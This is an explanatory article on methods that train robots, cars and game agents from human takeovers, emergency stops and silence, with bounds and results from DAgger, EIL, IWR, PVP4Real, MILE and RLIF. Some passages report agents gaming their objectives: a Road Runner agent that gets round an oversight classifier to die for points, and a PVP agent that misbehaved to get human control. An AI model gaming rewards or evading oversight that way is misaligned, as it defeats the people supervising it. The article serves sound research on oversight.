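# Learning from human interventions, and why avoiding takeovers does not determine a good policy

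## How people supervise a deployed policy by intervening

Learning from interventions is a family of methods for improving a robot, vehicle or software agent while people are already using it. A human supervisor watches the system work and stops it or takes control when it behaves unacceptably. Engineers then train the system on the record of those interventions. The methods grew out of imitation learning, in which a system learns a task from examples of someone doing it. Most of their mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving numerical scores.

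Suppose a self-driving car is being tested with a safety driver at the wheel. The car closes too fast on a slower vehicle, and the driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. If the car copies the driver, it will learn to brake hard at the last moment. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) discusses a very similar case and says that copying is probably the wrong answer, because the car would do better to avoid situations that call for such a stop. The mistake it needs to correct came some seconds earlier, before the driver touched the brakes.

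### Policies, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning provides the terms for describing that mistake. The *state* s is the situation at one moment, including the car's speed and position and the gap to the vehicle ahead. The *action* a is what the car does next, such as applying a steering angle and a pedal setting. A *policy* π is the car's rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that the car chooses action a in state s. The *reward* r(s, a) is a number that scores a single step, for example a small positive number for progress along the road and a large negative number for a collision.

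Later rewards usually count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a collision three seconds away counts about 74% as much as a collision now. The *return* is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over the whole drive, and the best policy has the highest expected return.

The *value function* V(s) is the expected return if the car starts in state s and follows its policy. It is low when the car is closing fast on another vehicle. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the expected return if the car first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, so it can be used to compare actions. At the last moment, Q is higher for braking hard than for holding speed. Five seconds earlier, Q is higher for easing off the accelerator, and the car's mistake was not easing off then.

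### Behaviour cloning and how its errors compound

Good driving is easier to demonstrate than to define with a reward, so *behaviour cloning* learns from demonstrations. An expert performs the task while engineers record each state and the action the expert takes in it. They then train a policy to predict the action from the state, much as they would train a spam filter on labelled mail.

The comparison fails because a car's steering affects what the car faces next, whereas a spam filter's verdict on one message has no effect on the next message. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) considered a task of T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and a cloned policy that departs from the expert's choice with probability ε per step in the states the expert visits. They showed that the policy's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. Roughly,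 the first mistake can come at any of the T steps, with probability about ε each time. The car may then be somewhere the expert never went, where the demonstrations give no guidance, and it may keep making mistakes for the rest of the task. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, although a hundred unconnected predictions would contain only 0.1 mistakes on average. Doubling the length of the task raises the bound to 40.

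Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) ran into this problem in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, while teaching a small quadrotor to fly through a forest with one cheap camera. A human pilot steers around trees early, so most of the demonstrations showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The cloned controller was slightly worse than the pilot, so it sometimes headed for a trunk and got closer than the pilot ever had. Only a hard turn would help at that point, and the demonstrations contained none.

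Later theory showed that error can grow more slowly or more quickly than quadratically with the length of the task. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that demonstrations alone can give linear growth if the expert is deterministic, the policy class includes the expert's policy, the policy uses the same parameters at every time step, and the fit uses the logarithmic loss, −log π(a | s). For continuous actions such as steering angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs systems that damp out disturbances by themselves, but in which a smooth, deterministic imitator of a smooth, deterministic expert still does exponentially worse in execution than on its training data as the task gets longer. The two results are compatible because the linear bound requires a very close statistical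 match to the expert, which a learner can achieve when choosing among discrete moves but not when it must reproduce a real-valued steering angle exactly.

These are worst cases. On a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, Foster and colleagues found that the loss did not grow between 50 and 500 steps when they scaled the reward to the length of the task. Simchowitz and colleagues found that more elaborate policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid their lower bound. But they also proved that if the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from expert trajectories can rule out exponential growth. In that case, the learner must also interact with the system or the expert.

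### DAgger

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduces DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which trains a policy over several rounds with an expert's help. In the first round, the expert demonstrates the task and the engineers train a policy to imitate the demonstrations. In each later round, the current policy runs, the expert labels every state it reaches with the right action, and the engineers fit a new policy to all the labels gathered so far. At the end, they keep the policy that did best in validation. The labels therefore cover the states the learner actually reaches, including those that result from its own mistakes.

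Write J(π) for the total expected cost of a policy and π* for the expert's policy. After enough rounds, at least one policy in the sequence satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant.

Here ε is the error of the best available policy on the states collected over all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound grows linearly in T only while u stays small. In driving, u is usually small because a competent driver can undo a clumsy steering move within seconds. On a cliff road, however, one bad move may ruin the rest of the journey, in which case u approaches T and the bound is quadratic again. The proof also needs a learning procedure whose average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight, and a policy class that can imitate the expert well.

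Ross, Gordon and Bagnell compared behaviour cloning with DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the track floats in space and a badly steered kart falls off. With behaviour cloning, more laps of expert driving did not improve the policy, because each lap looked like the last and none showed a recovery. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding one lap of new labels, the policy never fell off.

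### From labels to interventions

DAgger is difficult for the expert, as the forest flights showed. While the learned controller flew the drone, the pilot used a joystick to enter the commands he would have given. The system recorded these commands but did not send them to the drone. Because he could not see what his turns would have done, he often turned too sharply, and he reacted late when the drone swerved. Ross and colleagues drew a line on his screen to show roughly where each command would have taken the drone, and they let him label the flights afterwards from video replayed at a third of real speed. This produced better labels, but each minute of flight took three minutes to label.

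In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), ten participants taught a robot to separate one object from a cluster, both by demonstrating the task and by labelling the robot's own attempts afterwards. With 60 trajectories, policies trained on demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 40% for those trained on labelled attempts. The study was a small pilot, but in simulations with a perfect supervisor and an expressive model the two methods performed about equally. This suggests that much of the gap on the real robot came from the people's labels rather than the algorithm.

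DAgger is also dangerous on a road, because an untrained policy has to make mistakes in a real car before anyone can label them. Some versions execute the expert's command at random steps, which prevents some mistakes but makes the steering respond to the driver at one moment and not the next. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that drivers experience this as lag in the controls and change their behaviour to compensate.

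The drone pilot could take over or force an emergency landing at any time. HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) collects data from such takeovers. The learned policy drives until the expert judges that the car has entered an unsafe region. The expert then takes control, steers back to safety and returns control when satisfied. In the test vehicle, the expert took over by turning the wheel and returned control by pressing a button. Kelly and colleagues began with 10,000 labels from ordinary driving and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulated tests of the same task, weaving between stationary cars, their policies improved faster and more steadily than those from DAgger or behaviour cloning, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. The method only suits systems where the supervisor can recognise danger and react before the system fails.

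### Stops, takeovers and requests for help

In a *takeover*, the supervisor acts in the system's place, and what the supervisor does while in control is the *corrective action*. An *emergency stop* only halts the system and does not show a better action. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019) used such stops during training to end attempts from which the agent had nothing more to learn and return it to its starting point. Their agent still received a reward for the task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) remove the reward and leave the learner with only a yes-or-no signal, which they regard as the simplest kind of human supervision to deploy. A stop needs only a red button, whereas a takeover needs a steering wheel or a joystick and someone who can use it well. The safety driver's braking is a takeover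 with a very short corrective action if the log keeps the pedal pressure, and an emergency stop if the log keeps only the moment the run ended.

So far the person has decided when to step in, which requires watching all the time. One supervisor cannot do that for a warehouse full of robots. In system-requested intervention, the system monitors its own performance and calls for a human. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses two triggers for this, novelty and risk. To detect novelty, it trains several copies of the policy on different samples of the human data. Where the copies disagree strongly, the state is probably unfamiliar. The risk trigger is needed because a robot can also fail in a familiar state, for instance while fitting a peg into a tight hole. The method estimates a Q-function for the discounted chance of reaching the goal and defines risk as one minus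 that estimate.

The user sets a budget, the share of time steps at which the robot may ask for help. With a budget of 1%, the robot asks for help when a state is more novel or riskier than 99% of the states it has visited. It takes control back only when its proposed action is close to the human's and its estimated risk has fallen below a stricter threshold, which keeps control from switching back and forth rapidly. Hoque and colleagues ran a study with ten users, each of whom ran three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. They report that the robots performed 80% better than with the next best algorithm and the people did 58% better at the concentration task.

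These gains depend on the system's estimates being accurate. If a car's estimate of its closing speed is wrong but has high confidence, the car will detect neither novelty nor risk and will not request help, so a safety driver still has to keep watching in traffic. Relying on requests for help makes more sense in the warehouse, where a missed request may result only in a dropped parcel.

### The deployment loop and its records

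The process is a loop, whoever starts the intervention. Engineers first deploy a *prior policy*, often trained by behaviour cloning, under supervision. In the version by Pronovost and colleagues, the policy picks an action, the world moves to its next state, and the supervisor stops the run with probability φ(s, a), where φ is the *intervention strategy*. This is a simplification, since a person with slow reactions responds to what happened a moment ago, and the paper's experiments include such delays. Once the engineers have enough runs, they update the policy and deploy it again, repeating until they find its performance acceptable.

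Retraining and redeployment are separate steps. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, notes that new observations can change a robot's next action without changing its parameters. Training does change the parameters, and the new ones need validation before release. Releasing them does not by itself put them in control of any robot. Each round of retraining and redeployment also gives the supervisor a different policy to watch. Kelly and colleagues accounted for this when they set a threshold for safe operation. At each takeover they logged their policy's "doubt", a measure of disagreement among several copies of it. They then averaged only the last quarter of the entries, because those came from policies most like the finished one.

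What a loop leaves behind varies a good deal from method to method.

| Method | Who starts the intervention | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Nobody; the expert labels every state | Each state that the policy visited, with the expert's action |
| HG-DAgger | The supervisor | Observations and corrective actions during takeovers; the policy's doubt at the start of each |
| ThriftyDAgger | The system | Steps under human control and steps under robot control, in separate sets |
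| Emergency-stop loop of Pronovost and colleagues | The supervisor | State, action, next state, and whether a stop followed |

Some recent studies keep complete records. *MILE* (2025) describes a system that records every interaction, with or without an intervention. For *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people each supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and the logs contain the full trajectories, the robot's own actions, the human actions and the final policies. For the car that nearly hit the vehicle ahead, the data available for learning would depend on the recording method. HG-DAgger's training data would begin when the driver braked. An emergency-stop log would include the whole approach and mark its last step, but it would not show how hard the driver braked.

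## What a takeover, a correction and silence each tell the learner

A complete log of the near-collision would include several minutes of uneventful driving, the approach to the slower vehicle, the moment the driver took over, and the hard braking that followed. A learner can use the timing of the takeover, the corrective action, and the silence before the takeover, when the driver did not intervene. Each supports a different conclusion and requires a different assumption about the driver.

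The timing of a takeover shows that by then the driver had judged the situation unacceptable, but not which of the car's actions was to blame. Even to conclude that the last few actions were bad, the learner must assume that the driver reacts quickly and took over because of the car's driving, rather than to stop for petrol. Kelly and colleagues found that timing can hold information about risk. They started simulated drives from similar positions on either side of the doubt threshold they had derived from takeovers. Drives that began above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as those that began below it, and 20 times as many departures from the road.

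The corrective action shows what the driver thought best in that state. Copying it makes sense if the driver is competent and the car can observe whatever the driver was responding to. If the driver braked for a child whom the car's sensors missed, copying the driver teaches the car to brake when the road looks empty to it.

Once a policy is reasonably good, most of the record is silence. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* that a lack of intervention indicates alignment with human preferences. This is true only if the driver was watching, would have noticed any problem in time, and would have acted on it.

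### Copying the correction alone

HG-DAgger trains only on corrective actions and the initial demonstrations, so the near-collision would add examples of hard braking to its dataset but none of easing off five seconds earlier. A policy could fit those examples perfectly and still close in on every slow vehicle.

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example with this structure. In terms of the car, the first decision is whether to hold its speed or ease off while the gap is wide. If it holds its speed, the gap nearly closes, the driver takes over and brakes, and the car has to learn a second decision, what to do when the gap is that small. If it eases off, it never gets that close. The example adds one penalty point for each step in the bad region and one for each failure to copy the driver.

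| While the gap is wide | If the gap nearly closes | Points for bad steps | Points for failing to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | Brake hard | 2 | 0 |
| Hold speed | Hold speed | 2 | 1 |
| Ease off | Brake hard | 0 | 0 |
| Ease off | Hold speed | 0 | 0 |

HG-DAgger minimises only the last column. The policy in the top row has a perfect score there, although the driver has to take over every time it runs. Spencer and colleagues prove that a policy learned from corrections alone can come close to the best achievable imitation of the recoveries and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that require them.

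The objective permits this, but HG-DAgger often does better in practice. Its dataset starts with ordinary human driving, which includes easing off in good time, and a driver who takes over early demonstrates an early correction. In the last round of training, Kelly and colleagues collected fewer labels than planned because the policy was already avoiding the unsafe regions. On the test vehicle, HG-DAgger had no collisions or road departures, while DAgger had one of each and behaviour cloning had one collision and six departures. Kelly and colleagues caution that they had too little road data for these differences to carry much statistical weight. The danger is greatest when supervisors take over late and the original demonstrations do not cover the approach.

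### Expert Intervention Learning

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues presented Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), a method meant to use the whole record, in *Learning from Interventions* (2020). The 2021 paper added the example above and an experiment with an inconsistent supervisor.

EIL assumes that the supervisor considers some set G of state-action pairs "good enough". While the robot stays in G, the supervisor leaves it alone, even if it chooses actions that the supervisor would not have chosen. As soon as it leaves G, the supervisor takes over and brings it back. This model suits tasks such as driving, where the user does not much care which of several acceptable options the robot picks. The learner tries to spend as little time as possible outside G and, with a weight λ, to choose the supervisor's actions in the states where the supervisor has control.

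The method learns a function Q(s, a) and always picks the action with the lowest value, so a high Q means a bad action, the reverse of the usual convention. Q only has to put state-action pairs on the correct side of a threshold B and give the supervisor's action a lower value than the alternatives. It is not an expected return, because there is no reward to add up and nothing requires the value of one step to be consistent with the value of the next.

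| Part of the record | Label | Constraint | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's steps, up to shortly before a takeover | Good enough | Q(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
| The robot's last steps before a takeover | Bad | Q(s, a) > B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
| Steps under the supervisor's control | Action to copy | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ | Sum over a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) |

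Engineers choose how many of the robot's last steps before a takeover to label bad. They can also label the supervisor's first few steps bad, because a good driver may have taken over when the car was already in a bad position. A step labeled bad can still be worth copying. For example, the driver may be right to brake hard in a state that the car should never have reached.

The first two penalties make up the bounds loss ℓ_B, which depends only on when the supervisor intervened. The third is the classification loss ℓ_C, which depends on what the supervisor did. The total is

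ℓ = ℓ_B + λℓ_C.

Suppose B = 0, λ = 1, and the car can only brake or hold its speed. Long before the takeover, Q for holding speed is −0.4, which satisfies the constraint and adds no penalty. Just before the takeover it is −0.2, which violates the constraint there and adds a penalty of 0.2. In the state where the driver brakes, Q is 0.5 for braking and 0.3 for holding speed, which adds another 0.2. Training to reduce the total penalty of 0.4 raises Q for holding speed at close range and lowers Q for braking there, until braking has the lower Q and is the better choice. As printed, the penalties are also zero if Q equals B everywhere, so a practical version needs a margin or some other way to exclude that useless solution.

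Like DAgger, EIL refits on all the data after each round, and it has a similar guarantee. At least one of the policies it produces has an expected loss of at most ε + γ on the states that policy itself reaches. The first term, ε, is the average loss across all rounds of the single set of parameters that is best in hindsight. The second, γ, is the average regret, which is the extra loss from not knowing those parameters in advance, and it shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. The proof assumes that the losses are convex in the parameters, so it does not cover neural networks, though engineers can still use the method with them.

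The guarantee also holds for ℓ_B alone, so EIL can learn from emergency stops without any corrective actions. Spencer and colleagues call the resulting policy near-optimal, but they mean near-optimal in bounds loss. A policy can have a very low bounds loss and still drive slowly or clumsily, as long as the supervisor would tolerate it.

### The driving experiments

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car, in simulation and on a real track with a human supervisor. At each step the car chose among 64 short paths by scoring each with a weighted sum of a few features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle and to the reference path. It drove the first part of the chosen path, then planned again. Each path covered 15 steps, about three metres, so the researchers labelled the last 15 steps before every takeover as bad.

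In simulation, EIL needed fewer samples than behaviour cloning, DAgger or HG-DAgger, whether the count covered all steps or only the expert's. EIL's model of the supervisor was correct by design, because the simulated expert had its own Q-function of the same form as the learner's and took over exactly when the car's action crossed a threshold.

The results for a right turn on the real car were more mixed. The table shows how many samples each method used before it could consistently avoid collisions, and how well it drove after 24 rounds of 70 steps. Jerkiness measures how much the steering angle keeps changing.

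| Method | Samples from the supervisor | All samples | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

Behaviour cloning never learned to avoid collisions within the experiment. HG-DAgger learned faster than EIL by both measures and kept slightly further from obstacles, but its final policy weaved from side to side. Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaving to a dataset full of sharp recoveries. EIL also learned from the smooth stretches in which the supervisor did nothing, and its steering was about 38% less jerky. On this evidence, learning from silence improved the car's ordinary driving but did not help it learn to avoid collisions sooner. The test used a single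 turn and a supervisor told to intervene as consistently as possible, so it does not show how the methods compare when the supervisor is less careful.

The 15-step window also limits what EIL could learn from the near-collision. At ten decisions a second, it covers only the last 1.5 seconds before the driver braked. The failure to ease off came five seconds before the braking, so EIL would label it good enough. EIL does not require Q's values to be consistent from one step to the next, so the bad label at the end of the approach does not spread back to its beginning. A planner that looks far enough ahead could still predict the problem. A longer window would include the mistake, but it would also label many harmless actions bad.

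### Keeping the robot's own steps

Later methods divide much the same record differently. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced *Intervention Weighted Regression* (IWR) for robot arms. Their tasks often have bottlenecks that require a precise sequence of movements, such as fitting a pod into a coffee machine. People tend to take over when the arm has trouble entering a bottleneck and return control once it is through. The timing of a takeover therefore shows where the difficult part is, and the corrective actions show how to get through it.

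IWR puts the human's steps in one dataset and the robot's in another, and clones equal numbers from each. If people controlled the arm 10% of the time, each of their steps would count nine times as much as one of the robot's. The robot's steps are included mainly to keep the policy stable. Without them, retraining may change the policy so much that it makes new mistakes where it used to work. Using silence this way assumes only that the old behaviour was worth staying close to, which is a weaker assumption than treating silence as approval.

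Three operators used smartphones as controllers to teach a simulated arm the coffee task. The initial policy succeeded 52.0% of the time. After three rounds, IWR reached 87.5% and HG-DAgger 69.6%. When Mandlekar and colleagues trained IWR on the data collected with HG-DAgger's policies, it still reached 85.6%. Most of IWR's advantage over HG-DAgger therefore came from how it used the data, rather than from better data.

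A weakness of IWR is that it also clones the robot's steps just before a takeover. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a system called Sirius, which divides its data into four classes: full demonstrations, interventions, the robot's ordinary steps, and the robot's steps just before an intervention. The operator took about two seconds, or 15 robot actions, to react, so the last class covers 15 steps.

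Sirius gives each step in class c the weight P*(c)/P(c), where P(c) is that class's share of the data and P*(c) is the share the engineers want it to have. They set the target share to one half for interventions and zero for pre-intervention steps, and leave the share of demonstrations unchanged. Ordinary robot steps make up the rest. Suppose the data contain 20% demonstrations, 10% interventions, 5% pre-intervention steps and 65% ordinary robot steps. Each demonstration step then has a weight of 1, each intervention step 5, each pre-intervention step 0 and each ordinary robot step about 0.46.

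Liu and colleagues report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real hardware than the best earlier methods. But a zero weight only removes the bad steps from training. It doesn't train the policy to avoid them, as EIL's bad label does. In the example of the braking driver, Sirius would stop copying the last two seconds of the approach but keep copying the three seconds before that, when the car should already have been slowing down.

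Their work on storage suggests that much of the silence was redundant. When they limited the memory to 500 trajectories and discarded those with the fewest interventions first, the policy did at least as well as with all the data, on tasks that had produced more than 3,000 and 1,600 trajectories. Discarding those with the most interventions first worked less well. This shows that a large amount of silence may provide little evidence, but not that silence is useless, because trajectories with interventions contain more corrections and more unusual situations.

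### Contrasting the two actions

When a human takes over, the system has usually already proposed an action. PVP4Real, the method in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025), uses both the human's action and the one it overrode. It trains a Q-function, where high values now mean good actions, towards +1 for the human's action and −1 for the system's. In the near-collision, braking hard would get +1 and holding speed −1 in the same state. This is more specific than EIL's bad label, which applies to a whole stretch of driving. A second term in the training objective trains the policy to copy the human's actions directly, as HG-DAgger does.

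For steps without an intervention, PVP4Real uses temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the value of each step to match the value of what comes next. With no reward, the target for Q(s, a) is simply

γ max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The labels at takeovers can thus affect the values of states in which nobody intervened. Peng and colleagues prefer this to cloning the robot's unlabelled steps, since it does not treat every one of them as an example to follow. They report that they trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch in 15 minutes, without a reward. The two tasks were avoiding collisions and following a person.

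A corrective action is good given the state, but having to make it is not a good outcome. This is why it doesn't work to give a reward of +1 for each step under human control and −1 for each overridden action. In their work on PVP, the forerunner of PVP4Real, Peng and colleagues explain that the agent never carries out the overridden action, so there is no next state from which to calculate its value, and only the positive reward remains. In a preliminary experiment, the agent failed to learn the task however much people helped it. The researchers explain that it earned reward by behaving badly, because this made the human take control.

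The same distinction affects how PVP4Real would treat the approach to the slower vehicle. Once the method has learned a value of +1 for braking in the state where the driver took over, that is the highest value in that state. With γ = 0.99, the target for the car's previous step is therefore 0.99, even though that step helped create the danger. Because Q is a neural network, the −1 for holding speed may also lower the value of holding speed in similar states slightly earlier, but the update rule does not guarantee this. PVP4Real would learn to ease off in time most directly if the driver took over when the car should have done so.

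### Modelling the decision to intervene

The other methods fix in advance what silence means. *MILE* estimates how likely the supervisor was to stay silent. It assumes that people have to decide before they see the robot's next action, so they compare their own preferred action with what they expect the robot to do. For a preferred action a_h, the probability of an intervention is

Φ(Q(s, a_h) − Q̄(s) − c).

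Q̄(s) is the average value of the actions the supervisor expects from the robot, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. The full model averages this probability over the actions the supervisor might prefer.

The values Q can be inferred from the human's policy, without a known reward. *MILE* assumes that the probability of a person choosing an action grows exponentially with its value, so the difference in value between two actions equals the difference in their log probabilities under the human's policy. One neural network can then represent this policy, which the robot will also use, and another can represent what the supervisor expects the robot to do. Training fits both networks to predict when the human did and did not intervene, and also fits the first to the corrective actions.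 Silent steps contribute to training through predicting interventions, without anyone labeling the robot's action as good.

In one test, a person supervised a real robot arm as it put an octagonal block through a tightly fitting hole. *MILE* reached 80% success after four rounds of three trajectories each, while the other imitation methods improved little. In a separate study with ten participants, it predicted their interventions better than a neural network classifier and better than a rule that always predicted silence. The model still simplifies people considerably, because it uses only the current state and assumes that supervisors have an accurate idea of what the robot will do.

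### When silence is not approval

A distracted driver is the simplest problem for any method that learns from silence. Suppose 10% of a car's actions are unacceptable, and an attentive driver would take over on 90% of those and never on the others. After a silent step, the probability that the action was unacceptable falls from 10% to about 1%. If the driver looks away half the time, at random, it falls only to about 6%. If the driver never looks up, it stays at 10%, however long the silence lasts. A silent step would look the same in the log in all three cases unless the log also recorded where the driver was looking.

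Random lapses of this kind weaken the signal, but EIL would still label every silent step outside the window as good enough. Spencer and colleagues ran the closest test in this group of studies, using an inconsistent supervisor in a simulated racing game. Its scores often differed sharply between states that looked alike, so some bad states were labeled good and some good states bad. EIL and HG-DAgger at first learned from fewer samples than DAgger, but both then stopped improving at a limited level of performance, even with more data of the same kind.

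A driver may also be watching closely and see no danger yet. Five seconds before the near-collision, the car was already making its mistake, but the gap was still wide and the driver had no particular reason to act. Widening the window before each takeover helps only when a takeover eventually comes. If the slower vehicle had happened to turn off the road, the driver would have stayed silent, and the log would contain the same approach with no sign of trouble. Some supervisors also see the problem and wait. *MILE* mentions people who let a robot fail in a way it can recover from before they take control, a behavior its model cannot represent.

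The hardest case is a driver who notices poor behaviour and tolerates it. The car may brake a little late, sit too close to the lane marking or take a slow route, and the driver may not think any of this is worth taking over for. Suppose that in *MILE*'s formula the driver's preferred action is better than the expected one by 0.5. If intervening takes no effort, so that c = 0, the driver takes over with a probability of about 69%. If c = 2, the probability is about 7%, and the driver stays silent 93% of the time while preferring something else. Whether people intervene also depends on the stakes, so they are more likely to stop an arm moving quickly towards a glass jar than towards a plastic one, even if the movement is equally careless.

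Supervisors differ in how much they tolerate, and this changes what a method learns from them. Spencer and colleagues varied the takeover threshold of their simulated expert and found that an intermediate level worked best. A very strict expert intervened so often that the car made few mistakes to learn from, while the car did not learn to drive with a very tolerant expert, who hardly intervened. Liu and colleagues had only one operator for each task, and note that their results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance of risk.

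An attentive supervisor with good foresight would remove the first two problems but not this one. EIL is the most explicit about it, since its definition of "good enough" allows the robot to choose actions that the supervisor would not have chosen. If one driver allows a late but safe stop and another takes over, the stop is in G only for the first driver. A supervisor stays silent for every action in G, from the best to the barely tolerable, so silence shows at most that the behaviour was acceptable to that supervisor.

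## Training a policy to avoid interventions

One family of methods relies as little as possible on silence or on corrective actions. It treats every intervention as a cost and trains the policy to keep that cost low. With φ(s, a) as the probability of an intervention, the *avoid-intervention objective* is to find the policy that minimises

E[φ(s₀, a₀) + γφ(s₁, a₁) + γ²φ(s₂, a₂) + …],

which is the expected discounted number of interventions. With γ = 0.99, a drive with one takeover at the very start scores about the same as a drive with two takeovers close to step 70.

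The learner has no access to φ. At each step it receives only e, which is 1 if the supervisor intervened and 0 otherwise. The expected value of e is φ(s, a), so −e can serve as the reward in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), originally titled *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions*, treats RLIF as the pure case of this objective, with no other term in the reward.

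Behaviour cloning penalises a car for choosing a different action from the driver's, even if the driver would have allowed it. Under the avoid-intervention objective, the car can do anything the driver would allow, including things the driver would never do. A task reward would score progress, comfort and fuel use directly, whereas this objective counts them only if the driver would intervene over them.

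### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

An early scheme, HIRL (Human Intervention RL), combined a task reward with a penalty for interventions. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) designed it in *Trial without Error* so that an agent could learn a task without making a single catastrophic mistake. A person sees each action before it takes effect. If the action would be catastrophic, the person sends a safe one to the game instead and replaces the agent's reward for that step with a penalty. On all other steps, the agent gets the game's ordinary reward.

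Nobody can watch the 100 million frames that such an agent may need, so the person stopped after about four and a half hours. A classifier called the Blocker, trained on the game images to predict which actions the person would have blocked, took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. Saunders and colleagues set its threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, even though this meant blocking some harmless actions.

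Nothing that happens in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so the researchers had to define one for each game. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. They chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment without any skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong would not have qualified, because the decisive error often comes hundreds of frames before the point is lost.

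Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell by a factor of 50, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

The Road Runner agent could earn more points by dying at just the right time, because it then repeated part of the first level, where more points were available than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, which was to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data probably contained few images like that, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut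 the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

Saunders and colleagues also tried the penalty without blocking the agent's actions. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agents learned to avoid most catastrophes but kept causing some. In Pong, the reason was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses something it has learned while it trains on other data. Long after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action in a dangerous state still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. When the researchers froze the network and had it always choose its most probable action, it stopped attempting catastrophic actions. A policy that avoids interventions well produces hardly any new examples of what to avoid, so a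 system that continues training may need to keep some old ones.

The same scarcity makes supervision expensive. Saunders and colleagues calculate the human time as

seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong, the human watching time was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, a little over four hours. The second factor, 166, was small because an untrained agent makes mistakes constantly. It rose to about 100,000 after the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, and starting with such a careful agent would have required 110 days of watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, the estimate was at least a year. A robot or car in use starts out more like the careful Pong agent, because its policy is already fairly competent.

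### RLIF, step by step

RLIF removes the task reward and the Blocker. One round of training works as follows.

1. The policy runs while the supervisor watches. Its memory, called a replay buffer, may already contain a few demonstrations, with a reward of 0 on every step.
2. If the supervisor intervenes at step t, the transition just before it, from s_{t−1} through a_{t−1} to s_t, gets a reward of −1. Every other transition gets 0.
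3. The supervisor may take control for a few steps and then hand it back, as often as necessary in one episode. These steps go into the buffer too.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on everything in the buffer, and the next round begins.

The buffer holds actions chosen by the human and by older policies, so the algorithm has to be *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from actions the current policy did not choose. Luo and colleagues used RLPD, which trains a *critic* to estimate Q and an *actor* to choose actions with high estimated Q. RLPD can make several updates for each new step of experience, so it learns more from a small amount of human supervision.

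RLIF learns from the corrective actions without copying them. They show what happened when somebody acted differently in a bad state, and the critic can use this to judge actions that the policy would not have tried. A step under human control has a reward of 0, the same as an uneventful step under the policy's control. A takeover therefore brings a penalty of 1 and no reward, so the policy has no reason to misbehave to get help, which is what the agent in Peng and colleagues' preliminary experiment did.

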